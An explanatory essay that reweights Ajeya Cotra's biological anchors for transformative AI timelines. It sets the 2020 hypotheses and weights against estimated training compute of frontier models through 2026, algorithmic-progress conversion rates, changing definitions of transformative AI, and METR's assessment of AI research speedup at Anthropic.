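# Reweighting the biological anchors after AI training runs passed the human-lifetime estimate

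## The biological anchors and the weights they were given in 2020

The biological anchors framework estimates how much computation it would take to train transformative artificial intelligence, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, set out the framework in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a four-part draft report. It contains six hypotheses about the computation required, each based on something in biology, such as the activity of one brain from birth to adulthood, or of all animal brains since the first neurons. Cotra gave each hypothesis a probability and combined them, weighted by those probabilities, into her estimate.

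*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) traces brain-based forecasts of AI back to Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who worked from the number of operations a brain performs each second. In 1988 Moravec predicted human-level AI for 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Kurzweil and Legg, writing around 2000, both predicted the late 2020s. Cotra differed mainly by considering training, the long and costly process that produces a model, as well as the speed at which the finished model runs. Scott Alexander's 2022 summary, *Biological Anchors*, mentions a Japanese supercomputer capable of 1e17 operations per second, which was more than enough to run the model Cotra had in mind, but no machine at the time was nearly powerful enough to train it.

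Combined with forecasts of computing prices, budgets and better algorithms, the mixture gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, the post that released the report, Cotra described the estimates as "very much in flux". In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander considered the report the landmark timelines forecast of the early 2020s, but judged its headline date about twenty years too late. Much of that error came from outside the six hypotheses. But evidence since 2020 bears on the hypotheses too, because companies have now trained models with more computation than the smallest of the biological quantities.

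### The question Cotra asked

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. These totals are so large that people write them in shorthand, where 1e24 means a 1 followed by 24 zeros. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so 1e27 is three orders of magnitude larger than 1e24.

Cotra asked how many FLOP it would take to train a transformative model with the algorithms and network designs of 2020. She allowed researchers two to five years of effort to work out the training run, so the designs did not have to be ready to use in 2020. Fixing the algorithms at 2020 let her move everything that changes with time into a separate calculation. Her answer is a probability distribution over the number of FLOP required.

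The number is hypothetical, and most of its range was far beyond what anyone could afford in 2020. A dollar then bought about 1e17 FLOP, so a run of 1e33 FLOP, near the middle of Cotra's range, would have cost ten quadrillion dollars. That is about twenty times all the money in the world, according to *Biological Anchors*. Cotra used the figure as a starting point, from which she projected how cheaper chips and better algorithms would lower the cost.

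Cotra also set a high bar for "transformative" AI. She had in mind a single trained model that, with many copies running, would speed up economic growth about tenfold, from roughly 3% a year to roughly 30%. The model could do this by replacing workers across a wide range of jobs or by doing the hardest parts of science and engineering. According to *Biological Anchors*, she thought it might be more likely that many interacting systems would bring about the change together. She saw reasons to treat the single giant training run as an upper bound on how long the change would take and other reasons to treat it as a lower bound, so she used it as a central estimate.

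Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, explains the reasoning behind biological anchors in a 2022 explainer. The brain is proof that general intelligence is possible, so the computation in the process that produced it is at least a hint about how much is enough. The estimate depends on which process one counts. Treating a childhood as the brain's "training" gives an answer seventeen orders of magnitude lower than counting the more than half a billion years in which natural selection shaped nervous systems.

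An anchor is a biological quantity. An anchor hypothesis is the probability distribution over training requirements that Cotra built around that quantity, after adjusting for how human engineering compares with nature's. The median of the distribution can be far from the anchor, as it is for the human lifetime.

### From one lifetime to a thousand

The lifetime anchor takes one line of arithmetic. Joe Carlsmith, a colleague of Cotra's, had put the brain's processing somewhere between 1e13 and 1e17 FLOP per second. A rough argument supports a figure near the middle: the brain has up to about 1e15 synapses, the connections between neurons; each passes a signal about once a second; and one signal does the work of about one FLOP. Cotra therefore took 1e15 FLOP per second. She supposed that an intelligent person needs about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to get from infancy to peak productivity:

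1e15 FLOP per second × 1e9 seconds = 1e24 FLOP

The billion seconds include sleep, which hardly matters at this level of precision. The main uncertainty is the brain's computing speed. Carlsmith's range alone would put a lifetime anywhere from 1e22 to 1e26 FLOP.

Even in 2020, 1e24 FLOP was a modest amount of compute. DeepMind had already used about 1e23 FLOP to train AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft, at a cost of around a million dollars. A full lifetime's worth would have cost about ten million. Cotra did not believe that ten million dollars was enough to train an AI that could bring about a second industrial revolution. She centred the lifetime hypothesis about three orders of magnitude above 1e24 FLOP, for four reasons.

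The most concrete argument is that models already needed far more data than a person gets from a lifetime of experience. OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 language model, on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which Cotra converts to about a hundred lifetimes at human reading speed. OpenAI Five, which plays the game DOTA, took about 200 lifetimes of play, and AlphaStar about 10,000. None of these systems came near to being transformative, and she saw no reason to expect models to need less data as they grew. The comparison is informative but indirect, because experience is not the same as compute. GPT-3 is so much smaller than a brain that it read its hundred lifetimes of text using less than one lifetime's compute. The multiples apply to compute only if a transformative model also has to be roughly brain-sized.

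For her other hypotheses, Cotra had assumed that an artificial model would need about ten times the brain's computation for each second of experience, to allow for less efficient design. A bigger model also needs more data, so a tenfold increase in size raises the total training computation about a hundredfold. A hypothesis about that total has to account for both effects.

She also drew on a brief comparison of human inventions with their natural counterparts by Paul Christiano, a technical adviser on the report. The inventions tended to be one to three orders of magnitude worse than their counterparts in energy use, and three to five orders worse in manufacturing cost. Cotra thought the brain's speed was analogous to a device's energy use, and a lifetime of learning to its manufacturing cost. Because this argument rests one analogy on another, it probably deserves less trust than the figures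 on data.

The last reason is that evolution gives babies some built-in abilities, which may include a tendency to notice faces, a sense of how objects hold together, and a readiness for grammar. A model would have to acquire these through extra training, or its designers would have to find a way to build them in, and either would use compute.

Cotra says she settled on a median of three orders of magnitude "somewhat arbitrarily", and none of the four arguments yields that number. Her distribution is very wide, with a spread of about five orders of magnitude and a long tail towards larger amounts. If a lifetime is the right anchor, there is about an even chance that a thousand lifetimes of compute would be enough, but the requirement could be very much greater. The median is therefore about 1e27 FLOP, rising to about 1e28 once she discounts amounts of compute that companies had already tried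 or could easily have afforded.

### Brain-sized networks and the length of a task

Most of the weight, 65%, went to hypotheses that take only the brain's computing speed from biology, not the total computation of any historical process. They estimate how much computation it would take to train an artificial network of about the brain's scale with current methods. In *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, then head of Open Philanthropy, asks more simply how much it would cost to train a model as big as a human brain to do the hardest things people do.

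Cotra measured experience in subjective seconds, a unit that applies to machines running at any speed. One subjective second is the amount of experience a human processes in one second. People read three or four words a second, so for a language model one subjective second is three or four words, however fast the hardware processes them. A model that performs a thousand times as many FLOP per second as a brain, but also reads a thousand times as fast as a person, uses the same compute per subjective second as a person. Cotra's central guess for a transformative model was 1e16 FLOP per subjective second, ten times her figure for the brain.

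The other factor is the effective horizon length, which is how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change to a model made it better or worse. *Biological Anchors* compares playing a slot machine, where the result is clear within a second, with starting a company, where the result may take ten years. The effective horizon can be much shorter than the task. A game of DOTA lasts about twenty minutes, but OpenAI Five reached strong play with a horizon of about two minutes, largely because its fast tactical skill made up for mediocre strategy. Training compute rises in proportion to the horizon, all else equal, so a task with feedback once a year takes about thirty million times as much compute to learn as one with feedback every second.

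Nobody knew what horizon a transformative model would need. Cotra called it her biggest source of uncertainty, and Karnofsky reports that the technical reviewers found it the most contentious part of the analysis. If predicting the next few words teaches a model most of what it needs, a horizon of seconds may be enough. If the model has to learn as quickly as a human, the horizon may be closer to that of natural selection, which took roughly a generation to test each change in an animal's ability to learn.

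Cotra divided the possible horizon lengths into three bands, each spanning a factor of a thousand. The short band runs from one subjective second to about 17 minutes, with a median of 32 seconds. The medium band runs from about 17 minutes to about twelve days, with a median of nearly nine hours. The long band runs from about twelve days to about 32 years, with a median of one year. (Her text gives 8.8 hours as the bottom of the long band, which must be a slip, since a median of one year fits only a band that starts at twelve days.) The model is the same in all three bands, so the longer horizon alone raises the median requirement from 1e31 FLOP in the short band to 3e34 in the medium band and 1e38 in the long band.

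### Six hypotheses and a remainder

Two hypotheses draw more directly on evolution. The genome hypothesis keeps the brain-sized model and the long horizon but assumes that training has to set only about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, some 750 million, so training needs far less computation. The evolution hypothesis assumes that repeating what natural selection did would take as much computation as all nervous systems combined have performed since the first animals with neurons, about 1e41 FLOP. Cotra kept the median for the evolution hypothesis at that figure, with a tail towards smaller amounts.

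| Hypothesis | Rationale | Median requirement (FLOP, 2020 algorithms) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training costs some multiple of what one brain computes while growing up | 1e27, or 1e28 after the discount for compute already tried | 5% |
| Short-horizon network | A brain-sized model can learn from feedback within seconds or minutes | 1e31 | 20% |
| Genome | Training has only about a genome's worth of information to find, over long horizons | 3e33 | 10% |
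| Medium-horizon network | A brain-sized model needs feedback over hours or days | 3e34 | 30% |
| Long-horizon network | A brain-sized model needs feedback over months or years | 1e38 | 15% |
| Evolution | Training has to repeat the search that natural selection carried out | 1e41 | 10% |
| None of these | Even evolution's total would fall short | above the evolution range | 10% |

A weight in this table is the probability that a given hypothesis describes the *least* compute that would suffice. If a thousand lifetimes of compute would suffice, evolution's total presumably would too, but that case counts only toward the lifetime hypothesis's weight.

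For this reason Cotra worked partly from the top down. She first put a 90% chance on 2020 algorithms working with the compute of an evolution-sized run or less, and an 80% chance on their working with the compute of the long-horizon network or less. She regarded the long-horizon network as a "naive default", a view that makes standard or slightly pessimistic assumptions at every step. She then set the weights for the anchors below it one at a time. The medium horizon got the most because human feedback, or breaking long tasks into shorter pieces, might plausibly shorten a horizon of months by a factor of a hundred or a thousand. The short horizon got 20%, partly because several researchers had told her that learning to predict what comes next might take up most of the training compute. The genome got 10% despite her doubts that anyone could quickly design so compact a network. That left 15%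 for the long horizon and 10% for evolution.

Cotra gave the lifetime hypothesis 5% because it conflicted with the evidence she saw. Machine learning models consistently needed many more examples than people do. And if the hypothesis were right, there was a fair chance that a company could already have trained a transformative model for between $30 million and $1 billion, which plenty of companies could spend. She could see only two ways for the hypothesis to be true. Either a model far smaller than a brain and trained on feedback every few seconds would be enough, or researchers would soon find a way for a large model to learn from vastly less data than the trends implied.

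These weights are her own careful guesses, and she didn't calculate them. She thought a reader could defend 25% for "none of these", though not 50%, and could put the 80% as low as a third.

The figures vary slightly between sources. The third part of the report gives the lifetime median as both 1e27 and 1e28, while the fourth, which turns compute into dates, uses 1e28. The other five medians are the same in both parts. Summaries of the report differ from it too. Epoch AI swaps the weights of the short and long horizons and changes some of the medians by up to a factor of ten. *Biological Anchors* gives the correct weights but rounds the three network medians down to 1e30, 1e33 and 1e36. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* gives 1e45 for evolution, where Cotra gives 1e41.

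### Passing the anchor

The most harmful simplification in Alexander's *Biological Anchors* is in its list of six estimates of training compute, which gives 1e24 FLOP for the human lifetime. That figure is the anchor itself, and the median of Cotra's lifetime hypothesis is at least a thousand times higher. Alexander's version of the hypothesis would be easy to test and would by now have been refuted. Google used about 2.5e24 FLOP to train its language model PaLM, as Epoch AI noted in May 2022, and no industrial revolution followed.

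PaLM is only weak evidence against the lifetime hypothesis as Cotra defined it. Its compute was about 1/400 of the original median and 1/4,000 of the discounted one. A believer in the hypothesis would have expected a run of that size to fail because it had too little data, too small a model and no inheritance from evolution, the same reasons that led Cotra to raise the median. She had also removed much of the probability near 1e24 FLOP before assigning the 5% weight, so that weight already partly accounted for a failure at that scale.

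Evidence against the hypothesis has to come from larger training runs, and it builds up gradually. If a run of 1e28 FLOP with 2020 algorithms produced nothing transformative, it would rule out about half of the distribution but leave the long upper tail, part of which overlaps with the short-horizon network at 1e31 FLOP. Later runs are harder to interpret because engineers get more from each FLOP than they did in 2020, so a run's raw total understates how far up Cotra's scale it reaches.

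## Putting today's training runs on the 2020 scale

Placing a 2026 model on Cotra's scale requires knowing how much compute its training run used and how many times as much compute 2020 algorithms would have needed for the same result. Outsiders can guess the training compute to within about a factor of ten, but estimates of the multiplier differ by a factor of more than ten thousand.

### What the largest runs used

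GPT-3's compute follows from two published figures. The model has 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens. Training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token:

6 × 1.75e11 × 3e11 ≈ 3e23 FLOP

That is about a third of the lifetime anchor. PaLM passed the anchor in April 2022 with 2.5e24 FLOP. Leading companies then mostly stopped publishing the figures needed to calculate training compute, so the later numbers are third-party estimates. By those estimates, OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, was probably the first model above 1e25 FLOP, at around 2e25. The first runs above 1e26 seem to have come by early 2025, with xAI's Grok 3 the clearest case.

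Guesses for 2026 were higher still. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, quotes AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's speculation that Mythos took around 1e27 FLOP. Greenblatt based the figure on Anthropic's overall supply of compute, and it roughly matches Epoch AI's long-run trend in training compute.

Anthropic then gave a lower figure. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the company's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 1e26 FLOP. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, said the same day that outsiders usually overestimate the compute behind Claude, and that many of the models had used far less than 1e26. As backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's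 Shortform*, the total covers all of training, both pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and the reinforcement learning that follows, in which it practises tasks and is rewarded for success.

Vladimir Nesov, who publishes detailed guesses about frontier models, revised several of them in a reply to that post. Nesov had put Anthropic's Opus 4 models at 3e26 FLOP, assuming that each used 650 billion parameters per token and trained on 120 tokens per parameter. Nesov now guesses 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, which gives about 7e25 FLOP by the calculation used above for GPT-3, a quarter of the old figure. Nesov also cut the estimate for Anthropic's next big pretraining run, due in January 2027, from 6e27 to 1.5e27 FLOP.

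McCandlish's statement covers only most of this year's Claude models, so some may have used more than 1e26 FLOPs. Nesov thinks Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's largest models, probably did, and tries out a figure of 3e26 for Fable 5.0. Other companies' runs may also be larger, because Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on McCandlish's statement. Reasonable working estimates for late 2026 are about 1e26 for an ordinary frontier model and 3e26 to 1e27 for the largest.

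These totals can leave out compute that contributed to the result. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because companies need so much of it for experiments and for generating artificial training data. Nesov suspects that one of the Opus models was trained partly on the output of the larger Mythos 5. If so, the Opus model's own total is too low to compare with Cotra's medians, because training would have produced a worse model without that output.

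### Converting to 2020-equivalent FLOP

The conversion multiplies a run's compute by the improvement in algorithms since 2020. If the compute needed for a given result falls by a factor *g* each year, then after six years

2020-equivalent FLOP = FLOP used × *g*⁶

Because the yearly factor is raised to the sixth power, modest disagreements about *g* turn into enormous ones about the result.

| Fall in the compute needed | Gain over six years | A 1e26 run becomes | A 1e27 run becomes | Medians that the 1e26 run passes |
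|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half every 3.5 years (Cotra's 2020 report) | 3.3 | 3e26 | 3e27 | None |
| Half every 16 months (image classifiers, 2012–2019) | 23 | 2e27 | 2e28 | Lifetime before the discount (1e27) |
| Threefold a year | 730 | 7e28 | 7e29 | Lifetime before and after the discount (1e27 and 1e28) |
| Sixfold a year | 47,000 | 5e30 | 5e31 | The same two; it reaches half of the short-horizon median (1e31) |

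If algorithms have improved at the rate the 2020 report assumed, a 1e26 run is still below the median of the lifetime hypothesis. If they have improved threefold a year, the run is well above that median but more than a hundred times below the short-horizon network's. At sixfold a year, it almost reaches the short-horizon median, and a 1e27 run exceeds it. No run in the table reaches the next median, 3e33 for the genome hypothesis. A 1e27 run would reach it only if algorithms had improved about twelvefold every year since 2020.

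Six years of progress may also be too many to count, because Cotra already allowed researchers two to five years to work out the training run. Some of what people now call algorithmic progress, such as finding the right balance between model size and amount of data, is that kind of work. Starting the count two years later lowers the threefold figure from 7e28 to 8e27, slightly below the discounted lifetime median, and the sixfold figure to about 1e29.

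### Where the rates come from

Cotra had little evidence about algorithmic progress in 2020, and wrote that she had spent less time on it than on the other three main parts of her model. Her main source was *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), in which Hernandez and Brown trained six leading image classifiers, published between 2012 and 2019, until each matched AlexNet, the best classifier of 2012. The 2019 model needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet had used, so the compute required halved about every 16 months. Paul Christiano read an older study of six other fields as showing halving times of 13 to 36 months.

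She then assumed slower progress than either source had found. Image classification has a clear score that thousands of researchers can work to improve, but nobody can measure progress on a transformative model until one exists. Such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and motor control. She expected many readers to change her assumption, and some to change it in the opposite direction.

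The opposite direction was the right one, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, which names this as the forecast's biggest error. Matching AlexNet had become an easy task, on which researchers had already found most of the savings. Later work found that measured progress can be ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones. (Alexander puts Cotra's rate at 30% a year, slightly faster than a halving every 3.5 years. It would turn 1e26 into 5e26, which still passes no median.)

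The threefold rate is now the usual one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) attributes it to a 2024 analysis of several hundred language models by Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) also gives threefold a year, but the same passage says that efficiency in fields such as language modelling and image classification has risen tenfold every two to five years, or 1.6-fold to 3.2-fold a year. Threefold is near the top of that range, and at the bottom a 1e26 run converts to only 1.6e27.

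The 2024 analysis estimated that efficiency rose 22,000-fold from 2012 to 2023, or about 2.5-fold a year. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, cite an argument that this total may be about ten times too high, because newer models also tend to be larger and the statistics do not fully separate the effects of date and size. With that correction, the rate is about twofold a year, and a 1e26 run comes to roughly 6e27 on the 2020 scale.

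The sixfold rate comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who measured progress by test results. No single test works for long, because models soon get nearly everything right. The researchers therefore combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 tests, into one scale. Each model has a capability *C* and each test a difficulty *D*, and the model's expected score is

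score = σ(α(*C* − *D*))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 100%, and α sets how sharply scores on that test rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. Overlaps between the tests make it possible to compare old and new models that never took the same test. On this common scale, the compute needed to reach a given capability fell by a factor of about six each year.

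Ho and colleagues call their estimates higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them. That description is reasonable for most purposes, but the estimates are not close enough for this conversion, because a twofold difference in the yearly rate compounds to a factor of 64 over six years.

### The faster fall in pretraining loss

Progress in pretraining may have sped up in 2026, in which case no constant rate is right. In November OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Cotra, now at the evaluation group METR, analysed the figures with colleagues. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since, about seven times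 as fast.

Loss also falls when a company spends more compute, and METR's figures are for loss alone, so they do not show that algorithms were improving seven times as fast. METR put the speed-up at between four and ten times, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the loss figures from both companies. The same analysis found no speed-up of that size in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which applies Ho and colleagues' method to new models as they appear.

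gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a more mundane explanation. OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up its pretraining. The bend in the curve coincides with a model that the company's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming together at once. On this account OpenAI solved its scaling problem, applied a backlog of ordinary improvements, and then spent compute that it had not previously been able to use well. gw does not claim to know that this is what happened, only that other explanations have to do better.

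Anthropic's figures fit gw's account fairly well. By the numbers in 机器之心's article, Anthropic's loss fell from 0.313 in March 2023 to 0.250 in April 2026, or about 0.02 a year. Its released models then went from 0.250 to 0.237 within the year, at most about one and a half times as fast as before. Counting an unreleased November model at 0.225 brings the pace to about twice the earlier one, still far short of seven times. (The two companies measure loss on different text, so only the changes within each company are comparable.)

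Even if progress really did speed up, it would have had less than a year to affect the total. Nesov guesses that the new pretraining methods of 2026 are equivalent to about three times as much compute. That would raise a 2020-equivalent figure by half an order of magnitude, much less than the gap between the threefold and sixfold rows.

### Gains that grow with scale

A yearly rate also assumes that an improvement reduces the compute needed by the same factor in a small run as in a large one. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by removing recent improvements one at a time from a small modern language model and measuring how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Together, the improvements they tested reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten. Adding others from the literature brought the total to less than a hundred, far below 22,000.

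Most of the missing gain depended on scale. Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer, the network design behind GPT-3 and its successors, with the LSTM, the design it replaced. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolated to the compute levels of 2023, this trend implies a 352-fold gain from the change of design. A better balance between model size and data adds a factor of 3.7. Measured on a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88% of the gains the researchers could reconstruct.

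The transformer dates from 2017, so Cotra's "2020 algorithms" already included it. Dividing the full 22,000 by 352 leaves a factor of about 60 for everything else between 2012 and 2023. Even if all of that came after 2017, it would average only about twofold a year. Using the threefold rate from 2020 onwards therefore assumes that later researchers kept finding improvements about as valuable as the transformer. They may have, especially since 2023, but the historical average is poor evidence for it. The reconstruction is also uncertain, because the largest network in the scaling experiments had only 29 million parameters and the figures for large runs are extrapolations.

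Scale also affects which measurement to use. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) uses invented numbers to illustrate two ways a company could measure a year's algorithmic progress. Suppose the company trained its best model with 1e25 FLOP in 2025 and 3e25 FLOP in 2026. The first method is to estimate how much compute the 2025 algorithms would have needed to match the 2026 model. If they would have needed 1e26 FLOP, the gain is about threefold. The second method is to train a smaller model with the 2026 algorithms and only 1e25 FLOP, then estimate how much compute the 2025 algorithms would have needed to match the smaller model. They might have needed 2.5e25 FLOP, which would be a 2.5-fold gain.

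Davidson prefers the smaller figure for studying what would happen if algorithms improved while compute stayed fixed. The larger one is right for the anchors, because Cotra's scale measures how much compute the old algorithms would have needed to match the new model at its full size. The conversion should therefore include scale-dependent gains. But these have to be measured at the scale of the run in question, and nobody outside the companies has done that at 1e26 FLOP.

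### Better data, reinforcement learning and longer thinking

Much of the recent improvement may come from better data rather than better algorithms. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on different combinations of network designs and public datasets, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025, and compared their scores on ten fairly easy tests. At 1e19 FLOP of training compute, the newer data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and the newer designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

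A team in 2020 with the data of 2025 would have had most of that saving without any new algorithm, so a strict reading of "2020 algorithms" excludes gains from better data. On that reading, Patel and Han's factors make a 1e26 FLOP run worth about 4e26, close to the result from Cotra's slow rate. Including the data raises it to 4e27. Neither figure is strong evidence about frontier runs, because the experiments used ten million times less compute than a 1e26 run. Patel and Han expect careful data selection to matter less for large models. They also think new designs were valuable mainly because they made large runs possible, by preventing the failures that set in as models and computer clusters grow. If a 2020 design would break down at 1e29 FLOP, it has no equivalent figure until someone fixes it.

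Reinforcement learning is harder to classify. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. Their pretraining losses are nearly the same, but their capability scores are 127 and 149, and much of the difference comes from reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has a clearly better pretraining loss than o3 but scores only 137. An efficiency estimate based on pretraining loss therefore excludes the gains from o3's extra training, which an estimate based on test scores includes in full. This probably explains part of the gap between the threefold and sixfold rates.

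Whether o3 deserves that credit on Cotra's scale is debatable. By 2020, AlphaStar and OpenAI Five had already learned their games with reinforcement learning, but applying it to a large language model so that the model reasons through problems came later. On the other hand, Cotra wanted to know how much training would produce a model that can do the work, and a method that produces one with less compute is progress by that standard.

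The case for leaving out gains from longer thinking is better. Reasoning models write out many intermediate steps before they answer, so they use more compute each time they run. Epoch AI finds that top scores on its capabilities index have risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* adds that longer thinking and heavier reinforcement learning arrived within the same few months, which makes their effects hard to separate. On a coding test that allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, progress did not accelerate. Cotra counted the compute used to run a model separately from the compute used to train it. If a model scores higher because it thinks for longer, a comparison based on test scores counts the extra compute used to run it as a saving in training compute.

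The sixfold rate therefore looks too high for this purpose, and Cotra's own rate is almost certainly too low. The pretraining evidence fits a rate between twofold and threefold a year, which makes a 1e26 FLOP run equivalent to between 6e27 and 7e28 FLOP on the 2020 scale. That range runs from just below the discounted lifetime median to well above it. Counting reinforcement learning in full could reasonably raise the estimate by one or two orders of magnitude, bringing it close to the short-horizon network anchor.

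### The uncertainty about the brain

The lifetime anchor is as uncertain as the conversion. Carlsmith's range of 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP per second puts the anchor between 1e22 and 1e26 FLOP. That range is the product of two rough quantities. Between 1e13 and 1e15 signals cross the brain's synapses each second, and reproducing the effect of each one might take 1 to 100 FLOP.

At the low-end estimate of lifetime compute, AI passed the anchor before Cotra wrote her report, since GPT-3 used about thirty lifetimes of compute. If the median stays a thousand times above the anchor, it falls to 1e25 FLOP, which GPT-4 passed in 2023 even without converting its compute to the 2020 scale. At the high-end estimate, PaLM used only a fortieth of a lifetime, and most of the Claude models of 2026 still used less than one. The median then rises to 1e29 FLOP, slightly more than the 2020 equivalent of a 1e26 FLOP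 run, even at a conversion rate of threefold a year.

The estimates from the network hypotheses are more sensitive to the brain's speed than the lifetime estimate is, because their training compute changes about a hundredfold for every tenfold change in that speed. If the brain performs 1e17 FLOP per second, the short-horizon median rises from 1e31 to about 1e35 FLOP, beyond any training run in the table. If it performs 1e13, the median falls to about 1e27, and a 1e26 run exceeds it after adjusting for algorithmic progress since 2020, even at the rate Hernandez and Brown found for image classifiers.

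## Deciding whether transformative AI is absent, near or already here

A run's place on Cotra's scale shows how much compute a company has tried. Reweighting the anchors also requires judging what that compute achieved, and people defend three different judgments. If transformative AI has not arrived, then somewhere between 6e27 and 7e28 FLOP on the 2020 scale was too little, and any hypothesis under which this much would probably have been enough loses weight. If it has not arrived but is close, the requirement probably lies just above today's runs, and hypotheses with a lot of probability there gain weight. If it has already arrived under some weaker definition, the compute was enough, and the lifetime hypothesis, which has the smallest anchor, gains the most. The same training runs can therefore count for or against the lifetime hypothesis, depending on the threshold one sets for transformative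 AI, and Cotra has used two different thresholds.

### The bars of 2020 and 2022

The 2020 definition is based on AI's effect on the world. It requires a tenfold acceleration, a figure Cotra took from the industrial revolution, when growth in world output rose from about 0.1% to about 1% a year. When an interviewer for the podcast AXRP (2021) worried that the definition left open what the program would do, she replied that it isolated what people care about. Karnofsky, on his blog Cold Takes, instead defines transformative AI by the work it can do, which is essentially everything humans now do to advance science and technology.

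In 2022 Cotra lowered her threshold for transformative AI. She had been imagining a model that could do almost anything a remote worker can, especially scientific research. She now thought it would be enough to automate most AI research and engineering, provided this sped up AI progress many times over. If people would need ten years to get from a given point to an AI scientist, AI systems doing this work ten times faster would need one year, and the wider upheaval would follow almost as soon as it would have under the old definition.

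The lower bar reduces the required model size, because one field should be easier to automate than all of them. It also shortens the effective horizon. Cotra's main candidate for a long-horizon task had been efficient learning. To train a model to master unfamiliar skills quickly, each practice example might have to be a whole course of learning that takes a person hours or weeks. An AI that speeds up AI research may not need this ability, because it can stick to work that resembles its training data. That data is plentiful, and most of the reasoning behind a program is visible in the code, whereas much of the thinking behind a biology experiment is never written down. Many improvements in AI also come from small changes that researchers can test quickly.

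The savings could be very large. Moving from the medium horizon to the short one cuts training compute about a thousandfold. A model a tenth the size cuts it roughly another hundredfold. The short-horizon median of 1e31 FLOP would then fall to 1e29, just above the range for an ordinary frontier run today. (Cotra did not say how much smaller the model could be, so the factor of ten is only an illustration.)

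Testing the 2020 weights against the 2022 bar would therefore be a mistake, because the original medians describe a model that can do far more than AI research. Anyone who adopts the lower bar has to lower the medians too. In 2022 Cotra also raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35%. She listed the lower bar first among her reasons, so part of the increase reflects a change in what she was forecasting. She changed the bar openly and well before today's training runs. Choosing a new one now, when the results are known, would be much worse, because it is always possible to find a definition that current models just pass or just fail.

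### What growth statistics can show

Transformative AI has not arrived by the 2020 standard. World output is still growing by about 3% a year, the rate Cotra started from. At 30% growth, the economy would double in less than three years instead of about 23, a change people would notice without careful statistics.

The AI industry is growing much faster. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that revenue at frontier companies other than Google grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised eightfold rate in early 2026. Such fast growth in a small part of the economy could be the start of a transformation, but it would look the same if AI were becoming a very large but otherwise ordinary industry.

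Slow growth is also weaker evidence about training compute than it first appears, because Cotra's scale measures the compute needed to train a model that could transform the economy if people ran many copies of it. Companies take years to reorganise around a new technology, and governments can hold one back for decades, as they have with nuclear power. If a sufficient model already existed but hardly anyone had put it to full use, growth would still be about 3%, and someone who concluded that training had not yet produced such a model would wrongly reduce the weight on the smaller anchors.

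A better test is how much AI can do inside AI companies, where adoption is fastest. These companies have their best models before anyone else, know how to use them, and gain a great deal if the models can do research. If AI still falls short there, it probably lacks the ability. These companies are also where the 2022 bar applies.

### Research speed at Anthropic

The best evidence on this comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees, and examined internal data on models, compute and staffing. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised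 if the true speedup were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

The public part of the case rests on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. The tests cover well-specified tasks, and the best models are close to answering all the questions correctly.

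METR also saw stronger evidence that it could not publish. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. Outsiders therefore have to take much on trust, including METR's guess that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

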